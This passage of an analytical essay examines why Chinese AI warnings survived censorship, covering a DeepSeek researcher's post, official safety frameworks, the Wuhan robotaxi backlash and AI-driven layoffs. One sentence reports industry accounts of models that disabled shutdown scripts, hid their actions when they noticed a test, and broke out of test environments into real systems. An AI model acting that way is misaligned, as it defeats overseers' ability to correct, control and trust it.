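### Liu Shengyu's post

Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, published a post on his WeChat account on 13 September that combined several kinds of warning. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, quotes it at length. Liu writes kernels, the small programs that make a model's calculations run efficiently on chips. He expected AI to match him at this within six months to a year. He kept working because he thought other companies' models would end his career even if he stopped.

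Liu thought AI might lead to one of two extremes, either communism or the world of the video game Cyberpunk 2077, where a few technology companies control most resources. He wrote that communism would free productive forces and improve living standards, then broke off with "let's stop here; I'm worried this won't clear the censors otherwise". He showed no such caution about Anthropic, writing that if it controlled the most advanced AI, that would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

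The post passed 100,000 views in two days, according to the South Korean news site iNews24, and was still online on 18 September. Zhang found sympathetic coverage in the technology outlets Huxiu and 36Kr and in the state-owned Yicai. Readers' comments were overwhelmingly supportive, and some people called Anthropic "techno-fascist". DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked Liu to remove it. On 15 September Liu said he had not set out to write about how unlikeable Anthropic was.

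Liu's aside is a rare visible trace of self-censorship. It is puzzling because communism is the Party's official goal and he had written only good things about it. He may have feared a keyword filter, or he may have been about to compare the theory with life in China. He may also have been sharing a joke with readers who know the problem well. The aside shows what he expected of the censors, but not how they would have treated the missing sentences, which they never saw.

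Liu's aside about the censors stayed up, although King and colleagues had found that censors removed criticism of censorship at high rates. This is a weak exception, because Liu only mentioned the censors and did not complain about them.

Liu mainly published a warning about foreign companies, which all the theories predicted would survive, and a complaint about losing his work to AI, which should have been hard to find. His post was easy to find and had 100,000 views. But it drew attention because of his attack on Anthropic, and his employer, DeepSeek, is one of the best-known AI companies in China. An illustrator with the same complaint and no famous employer might have reached almost nobody.

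### Three explanations for the warnings' survival

All these articles and posts stayed online at least long enough for someone to copy or link to them, so established outlets and a well-placed engineer could publish such warnings during a surge of interest. What happened to ordinary users' posts is unknown.

The surviving warnings had little potential to spark collective action, which easily explains why censors left them up. Coxon accused two companies in California, and the coverage gave readers in China nowhere to gather. But the September warnings stayed up while many people were reading about them, so a small audience can't be the main reason they survived. This further weakens the idea that censors left "AI 2027" alone because few people read it.

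Officials had also accepted loss of control as a risk well before Coxon resigned. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) traces the concern to official safety frameworks of 2024 and 2025, and reports that Xi Jinping has stressed the need to manage both the risks within AI systems and the risks from their use. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that a third framework, prepared under the CAC's guidance, appeared on 14 September. It runs to about 130 pages in Chinese and English, so it can hardly have been written in the six days after the resignation.

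*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the standards committee TC260, supports part of what Coxon feared. It says that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of this will exceed human control. It cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their actions when they noticed a test, or broke into real systems from a test environment. It would look odd if the CAC ordered platforms to delete claims it had just helped to publish.

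This acceptance has limits. Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), and the framework makes promoting AI innovation the first priority. Calls for better controls fit the government's position, but the view that nobody can control superintelligence and that China should stop building it does not. In November the Party journal Qiushi went further than the framework and warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, but it did not call for a slowdown, as jacquesthibs (2026) points out in *Trump on superintelligence*. The Qiushi article came too late to explain what censors did in September.

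The third explanation is that the warnings were useful against foreign rivals. Coxon portrayed two American companies as reckless, and Liu's comparison with Hitler was worse for Anthropic than anything a diplomat could say. Yet the headlines of 10 September presented AI itself as the danger. The framework's criticism also covered Chinese developers. It said that users can remove or weaken the safety mechanisms of open models, and that developers can't then repair every copy. Chinese companies publish many of the leading open models. The framework also criticised closed models and accused "individual countries" of using export controls to cut off supplies, so it was clearly written with the rivalry in mind. But a document meant only to embarrass Americans would have left out the weaknesses of open models.

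All three explanations predict that nearly everything described above would survive censorship. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher would need posts for which their predictions differ. The table gives three invented examples and what each explanation, taken alone, predicts would happen to them.

| Invented post | Low collective action potential | Official acceptance | Usefulness against rivals |
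|---|---|---|---|
| "This Hangzhou company's next model could escape its makers' control." | stays up | stays up | deleted |
| "No state can control superintelligence, so China should stop building it." | stays up | deleted | deleted |
| "Meet at the American consulate on Saturday to protest against Anthropic." | deleted | stays up | stays up |

Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, provides a little evidence on the first example. The article describes growing safety concerns about Chinese AI systems and says that researchers and policymakers in China have acknowledged risks. If they can do so publicly, usefulness against rivals is not the whole explanation. Still, an expert who acknowledges a risk in general terms is safer than a user who accuses a named Chinese company.

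### Flooding or sincere hostility

Officials might have ordered the attacks on Amodei to distract people from the warnings. The speed of the response fits this explanation. The Global Times replied within a day and the ministry within two. On 15 September, the city news site of Chuzhou, in Anhui province, carried Xinhua's report under the same headline. But local sites routinely reprint agency reports, and the ministry was answering a question from a foreign journalist.

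The content of the attacks fits flooding less well. The commenters in Zhanggong's leaked e-mails changed the subject and almost never argued or taunted foreigners, whereas the Global Times argued with Amodei directly and told its readers that loss of control was a real danger. On 16 September another state newspaper, China Daily, published an opinion article titled *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Publishing it would be a strange choice if the authorities wanted people to stop thinking about dangerous AI.

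Hostility to Anthropic was also months old. In June the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily published *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) in response to a policy paper in which the company urged Washington to slow China's AI development. In July the commercial outlet TMTPost published *异教徒Anthropic，与全世界结仇*, whose title calls Anthropic a heretic that has made enemies of the whole world. It describes how Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using 25,000 fake accounts to hold more than 28 million exchanges with Anthropic's model, Claude. In response, Alibaba had its entire staff uninstall Anthropic's programming tool. TMTPost also mentions reports that the tool contained a hidden system for identifying and blocking Chinese users, and programmers who lost access could resent Anthropic without any prompting from propaganda officials.

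Another event could explain any rise in hostile commentary that week. On 8 September, the day Coxon announced his resignation, three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling American models. DeepSeek was one of the six, so Liu had his own reason to be angry. Hu Xijin, the nationalist commentator who had fallen silent in 2024, attacked the accusation the next evening, three days before Amodei's essay appeared. He also objected to a CIA official's remark that private Chinese technology companies were legitimate targets for espionage.

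Some of the arguments originated outside China. ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026) summarises a Global Times report that drew on American critics, among them the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who suspected Amodei of wanting control over AI more than safety. An editor who sincerely believes that Amodei wants to contain China may also have received an order to say so.

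State media most likely took up a resentment that many Chinese technologists already felt. Without a leaked directive, a researcher could test this by comparing state outlets with private accounts. Ordinary anger should have appeared in both at about the same time, while an organised campaign should have started in state outlets.

A researcher could also test whether the attacks diluted the warnings by counting articles. Suppose Chinese outlets published 100 articles on AI danger in the week before Amodei's essay and 300 in the week after, and 60 mentioned extinction in each week. The number of articles mentioning extinction would not have fallen, but a reader who opened ten articles at random would find about two that mentioned it instead of six. If 180 articles had mentioned extinction in the second week, coverage of the danger Amodei described would have tripled during the attacks on him.

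## Robotaxis and job loss: AI warnings close to protest

Taxi drivers in Wuhan are much better placed to organise than Chinese readers of the September warnings were. They know which company is taking their passengers, they see its cars every day, and thousands of other drivers in the city have the same complaint. If censors remove AI warnings that could help people organise, they had good reason to do so in Wuhan in the summer of 2024.

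### Wuhan in the summer of 2024

Baidu won permission in 2022 to run driverless taxis in Wuhan. Two years later its service, called Apollo Go in English and Luobo Kuaipao ("Radish Run") in Chinese, had several hundred cars there and was heavily discounting rides. Sixth Tone's *Baidu’s Mass Robotaxi Rollout Stirs Heated Debate in China* gives the price of a ten-kilometre trip as 4 to 16 yuan, against 18 to 30 yuan in an ordinary ride-hailing car. Drivers were already short of work, and in May the city had warned that the ride-hailing trade was becoming oversaturated. According to local authorities, a ride-hailing driver got 13.2 orders a day and a robotaxi up to 20.

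The taxi company Wuhan Jianshe sent a letter of complaint to the local authorities on 20 June, and people were sharing it on social networks in the second week of July, according to TechNode (2024). The company wanted lower taxes and limits on both robotaxis and ride-hailing cars. It said that falling income had forced it to take four of its 159 taxis off the road, according to a CNBC report on NBC New York's website, though CNBC could not verify the letter. Bloomberg's *China’s gig workers stress over their incomes as Baidu’s robotaxi fleet hits the streets* (2024) translates a line from the letter saying that technology should improve life but in reality "makes the lower class hungry".

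On Sunday 7 July an Apollo Go car hit a pedestrian, and videos of the person lying in the road were trending within hours. Baidu called the collision mild and said the pedestrian had been jaywalking. But Magramo, Tayir and Jiang, in *Super cheap robotaxi rides spark widespread anxiety in China*, cite a report in the Party's newspaper, People's Daily, that the car had run a red light.

The argument then moved from safety to jobs. In one hashtag, users asked whether driverless cars were "stealing people's rice bowls", the usual Chinese expression for taking away someone's living. The backlash became the second most popular topic on Weibo, where Magramo and colleagues report that more than 75 million users joined in. That number probably includes people who only read the posts. Even so, the backlash was a volume burst about a named Chinese company, with identifiable victims in one city.

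Officials replied to the public. Wuhan's transport bureau said that the taxi trade was "relatively stable" and that Apollo Go had 400 cars in the city, not the 1,000 that people were claiming online. Other reports put the fleet at about 500, and 1,000 was Baidu's target for the end of the year. Someone who had just passed a driving test asked on the Hubei provincial government's account what the point had been. The government replied that autonomous driving could not replace drivers in the short term.

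### The comments that stayed readable

The University of Nottingham's Ningbo campus lists two studies of what people wrote about the dispute, both from the same December 2024 journal issue. In *Chinese public attitudes to and research prospects of autonomous mobility services*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,809 popular comments from Weibo and TikTok (presumably Douyin, the Chinese version). They found four main themes: technological advancement, user experience, social and economic impact, and market competition.

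For *The effect of technological innovation on taxi-driver profession*, Sun, Jing and colleagues (2024) collected 22,835 comments from Weibo, TikTok and the lifestyle platform Xiaohongshu. Of these, 6,228, or 27 per cent, were directly about taxi drivers. The researchers sorted them with a topic model, software that groups words that tend to occur together and treats each group as a subject. The five largest subjects included the number of orders drivers received, their families' livelihoods, vulnerable workers and unemployment among drivers. Views of drivers' job security were mostly negative.

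Thousands of gloomy comments about lost work stayed up long enough for researchers to collect them, as the theory of collective action potential predicts for individual complaints. The subject was also near the top of Weibo's own list of trending topics, which is evidence against the prediction that friction would make such complaints hard to find. However, the dispute was more than a year before the CAC's campaign against pessimism, and platforms may have become more cautious since then.

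Neither study reports calls to strike as a separate topic, but this is weak evidence that nobody made any. Both samples include only what censors had left online. A model with only five topics would also miss a small group of comments even if censors had deleted nothing. If 100 of the 6,228 comments about drivers had urged people to boycott or obstruct the robotaxis, they would have made up 1.6 per cent of the total, and the model would probably have put them under unemployment.

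### An unconfirmed strike

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that someone told him taxi drivers had organised a "strike" against the robotaxis. By this account, the drivers repeatedly booked the cars and cancelled at the last minute, until the system was effectively paralysed. Sheehan searched online for any record of this and found none. He says the story may have been a rumour or a misunderstanding, or censors may have removed every mention of it, though he adds that they are rarely so thorough.

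Such a strike would have been collective action as King and colleagues define it, even if the drivers never met. It would also have been hard to photograph, because a robotaxi heading to a cancelled booking looks like any other.

We would expect to find no record if the strike never happened, but the collective action theory predicts the same if it did happen and the censors were thorough. Suppose an observer starts out thinking the strike is as likely to have happened as not. If censors completely erase one strike in five, finding no trace reduces the probability that it happened to about 17 per cent. If they erase four in five, the probability falls only to about 44 per cent. To interpret the missing record, the observer therefore needs to know how thorough the censors are, which is what the observer wanted to find out.

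Other evidence makes it somewhat more likely that the strike was only a rumour. Bloomberg's reporters rode in a robotaxi in Wuhan that July and spoke to drivers, some of whom said they weren't worried. Their article doesn't mention a strike, and neither does Sixth Tone's *In Wuhan, Robotaxis Put China’s Self-Driving Ambitions to the Test*, for which reporters spent three days riding in the cars and interviewed drivers. Chinese censors can't delete Bloomberg's articles, but reporters could have missed a short strike or left before it happened. In 2012 Weibo's managers let news of a taxi strike in Hangzhou circulate and hid only incitement, so removing all news of a strike in Wuhan would have been unusually strict.

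The main evidence for an organised strike is indirect. Several influential people in Chinese AI policy independently told Sheehan that events in Wuhan had made officials take job losses seriously. He thinks this effect was too large for a brief row on social media, and that an organised strike would help explain it. But the row came at a time of widespread anxiety about work, so officials might have responded strongly to the comments alone.

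Baidu could probably settle the matter, because its booking records would show any jump in cancellations and identify the accounts involved. Passengers unlock the cars with digits from their phone numbers, so drivers who took part would have been easy to trace and have a reason to keep quiet. Until somebody produces such records or finds participants willing to talk, the strike can't count for or against the theory.

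### The breakdown of 31 March 2026

Police confirmed a later disruption to the same service. On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go cars stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. The next day, AP reported a police statement that more than 100 had halted because of a "system malfunction" and that nobody was hurt.

Chinese outlets reported much more than the police statement did. On the hundredth day after the failure, the portal iFeng carried a harsh account, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026). It reports that some drivers behind the stopped cars could not brake in time and hit them, and that one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. The emergency buttons brought no effective help, and traffic police had to get people out. According to the article, the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, so their safety system stopped them where they were.

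One passenger told Chinese media that customer service answered the emergency call within seconds. But a later iFeng report, *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), quoted another who said the system repeatedly hung up on him and that he called the hotline more than 20 times before anyone answered.

Media also followed what the authorities and the company did next. On 2 April a city transport official promised to publish the results of an investigation. Five months later, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) pointed out that Apollo Go had still not explained the specific cause. The service had returned to some outlying districts in August. Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026) reported that in late November Apollo Go was testing cars on the roads again to prepare for a phased return to commercial service.

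*China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report that the government had suspended new permits for autonomous driving nationwide after the glitch in Wuhan. Fortune's Chinese edition published a version of the article three days after the original. It kept the description of protesters in Los Angeles smashing and burning at least six robotaxis in June 2025, along with a photograph of one in flames, so Chinese readers could learn about attacks on robotaxis in America.

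Critical articles about the failure were still appearing months later, even though it involved several things that might worry a censor, including a named company, an exact date, frightened passengers and an embarrassed city government. The specific details that Tai and Fu linked to censorship were not enough to stop coverage here. The collective action theory predicts this openness, because the stranded passengers had a grievance but no common plan. The police had also confirmed the failure, and 100 cars blocking main roads would have been hard to hide.

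The unconfirmed strike would have disrupted the same service in the same city as the breakdown, but the cause would have been organised drivers rather than a technical fault. If someone proved that the strike took place, the difference in coverage between the two events would be strong evidence that censors care more about organisation than embarrassment.

### Open discussion of AI layoffs

Concern about jobs has spread well beyond drivers. Sheehan twice asked a group of about 12 Chinese specialists, who advise on regulation and company policy, to rank seven AI risks by how much they worried about each over the coming decade. They ranked the effect on jobs sixth in early 2024 and second in early 2026, when it was almost level with misinformation. He calls the surveys "very unscientific", and with so few people, a few changed answers can move a risk several places. But official documents changed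 in the same direction. The government's AI safety framework of September 2025 warned of "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor", whereas the 2024 version referred vaguely to changing attitudes to employment.

Sheehan thinks the Party is also concerned about public anxiety. In March 2026 the People's Daily explained why AI was not stealing people's rice bowls, using the same phrase as the 2024 Weibo hashtag. Science and Technology Daily argued that anxiety about technology, like AI itself, had to be "controllable". It asked platforms to stop promoting the idea that people who don't use AI will fall behind. This advice was aimed at hype, not workers' complaints, but a cautious platform could easily apply it to both.

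Mainland publications have nonetheless reported plainly on the job losses. Caixin Global (2026) cites recruitment data showing that demand in the first quarter of 2026 was down from a year earlier by 29 per cent for editors, 23 per cent for customer service staff and 21 per cent for visual designers. It also describes an employee who adopted AI early but lost her job after her company found cheaper people to do the work with AI. Xinmin Weekly (2026), a Shanghai magazine, says companies no longer need to hire so many newcomers.

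Workers also speak openly. *His boss asked if AI could replace human coders* (Chan and Fu, 2026) quotes Fei Zhaojun, a Beijing programmer laid off with about 160 colleagues. He gave his full name to a foreign news agency and said that even if AI was "a disaster that leads to replacing all humans", people had to use it like everyone else. In Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026), an economics graduate says an internship at an AI company frightened her. She had asked on Xiaohongshu whether AI would replace her.

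These people blame technology or their employers, and none of them proposes collective action. Censorship may have little to do with that. An analyst told Chan and Fu that hostility to AI seemed far lower in China than elsewhere, and that people who feared for their jobs were often eager to try AI businesses of their own. Companies also have a reason to avoid creating large groups of angry workers. The Manila Times' *China Inc deploys 'quiet' layoffs as Beijing promotes AI adoption* (2026) reports that Beijing wants firms to adopt AI quickly, but not so visibly that job losses threaten social stability. Xinmin Weekly describes firms that cut recruitment instead of dismissing staff. Unlike workers dismissed on the same day, graduates who never got an interview have no shared date or workplace to organize around, and they don't have one another's phone numbers.

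### Rulings and guidelines

The state has also given workers some of what they might have protested for. Stephen G.'s *China on AI Job Loss* describes a December 2025 arbitration case in Beijing over a technology company that dismissed an employee because AI could do the job. The law allows dismissal after a major, unforeseeable change in circumstances, but the arbitrator ruled that adopting AI was the company's own choice. The company had to pay 791,815 yuan (about $114,000). In April 2026, a Hangzhou court published a similar decision about a man who had refused a demotion after AI took over his work (Fortune, 2026).

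State media praised the Beijing ruling for reassuring workers, but many Zhihu users were less impressed. They pointed out that few employees would go through arbitration, and that a company that lost would pay little more than the severance it already owed. Several complained that Chinese labour law did too little to punish employers. These comments mildly criticised Chinese policy on AI and jobs after the ruling had been made. They stayed online, which supports the collective action theory over the consultation theory.

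On 23 October 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines on AI and employment. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* reports that the guidelines favour introducing AI first where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous. They also encourage companies to warn employees before deploying AI on a large scale, and call for retraining and prompt payment of unemployment benefits. *China's AI Jobs Problem* (Farquharson, 2026) translates the guidelines as saying that local governments should "exercise prudence over the scope, intensity and pace" of deployment in labour-intensive industries.

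Farquharson considers this the first unequivocal call from such a high level to slow AI adoption, although the guidelines still strongly support spreading the technology. Chinese economists doubt that there is enough money for retraining and better social security. Some social media users who tried the new jobs the state promotes, such as labelling data for AI models, describe low pay, repetitive tasks and certificates that employers ignore.

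The guidelines reflect a similar concern to the taxi company's 2024 letter, in which the company asked for limits on a technology that was replacing drivers. But they advise caution without capping the number of robotaxis. The suspension of permits earlier in 2026 restricted the fleets directly, but it followed a technical failure, not a complaint about jobs.

### Deleted articles about unemployment

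Discussion of unemployment has not always been this open. In June 2023 Sohu News, a mainstream outlet, published nine graphics about social problems on Weibo, including one that showed youth unemployment above 20 per cent. By 15 June Weibo had replaced all nine with blank grey boxes, according to China Digital Times' *Weibo Censors Sohu News Infographics for Being Too Informative* (2023). The previous week an article titled "How Many Young People Are Actually Unemployed?" had disappeared from WeChat. It was by Caijing Eleven, a blog run by reporters from a respected financial magazine. Another critical article, with ten questions about the economy, was still online.

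Most of Sohu's numbers came from government bodies and major news outlets, and the original reports remained available. Weibo therefore created friction by deleting a convenient summary of information that anyone could still look up. Later in 2023, after the official youth unemployment rate reached 21.3 per cent, the statistics bureau stopped publishing the figure for several months.

No one was organising a protest around these graphics, so the collective action theory explains their deletion poorly unless censors feared that unemployed young people might gather in future. But if such a broad fear counts, the theory could explain almost any deletion. China Digital Times attributes the removals to growing sensitivity about criticism of the economy.

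Comparable deletions of articles about AI taking people's jobs are hard to find, though some may have gone unrecorded. China Digital Times preserves articles that platforms delete. Its Chinese edition reposted an essay about the hardships of ride-hailing drivers on 24 November 2026, but listed it among the editors' recommendations. The essay quotes an internet user who says driving has become so hard because many former passengers are now drivers.

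If the difference is real, it may depend on whom readers would blame. They would blame a national unemployment rate on the people who manage the economy, but would blame a designer's replacement by software on her employer or on technical progress. These causes are hard to separate because Caixin Global says the economic slowdown is causing layoffs and AI lets companies keep up their output with fewer people. The examples also come from different years. A better comparison would use two articles published in the same week that report the same number of lost jobs, one blaming AI and the other government policy.

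### Complaints as information

King and colleagues suggest that the leadership tolerates criticism in order to learn from it. If so, Wuhan is the sort of case in which it should learn something useful. By 10 July 2024, residents had left 324 messages about the robotaxis on the city's official message board, according to 钛媒体 (TMTPost). Some described cars that stood still at green lights or drove into a junction on red. One district's authority replied that the traffic police would regularly raise the problems with the company. Sixth Tone found complaints on a government website in which people asked for limits on robotaxis at rush hour or even a ban. Sun and colleagues presented their analysis of online comments as evidence for policymakers.

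Complaints about working conditions had led to new rules before. Stephen G. recounts that a magazine's 2020 investigation of the dangerous schedules imposed on delivery drivers caused public outrage. State media also criticised the delivery platforms, and in 2021 the government required looser delivery times and earnings of at least the minimum wage.

Still, a useful result doesn't show that officials tolerated the complaints in order to get it. Weibo earns money from popular topics, so it had its own reason to leave the debate up. The authorities in Wuhan had received the taxi company's letter before the public argument began, and they could have learned about blocked junctions from the message board without 75 million people joining in. The Weibo debate may have given officials a sense of how many people outside Wuhan were afraid for their own jobs, which a local message board could not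 provide.

Because the strike is unconfirmed, it is also harder to tell why officials changed their minds. If drivers did paralyse the service, officials may have feared organised workers and learned little from the online comments. If there was no strike, the change is better evidence that public complaints can inform policy.

The 2023 deletions fit the information theory in one respect. Sohu's graphics repeated figures the government already had, so it lost no information when they were deleted, whereas officials learned from residents' messages which junctions the robotaxis were blocking. But censors can also read a post before they delete it, so the government mainly loses the complaints that people stop writing afterwards. A researcher could therefore test the theory by following people who complain about robotaxis or layoffs and checking whether those whose posts disappear report fewer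 problems later, including on official message boards.
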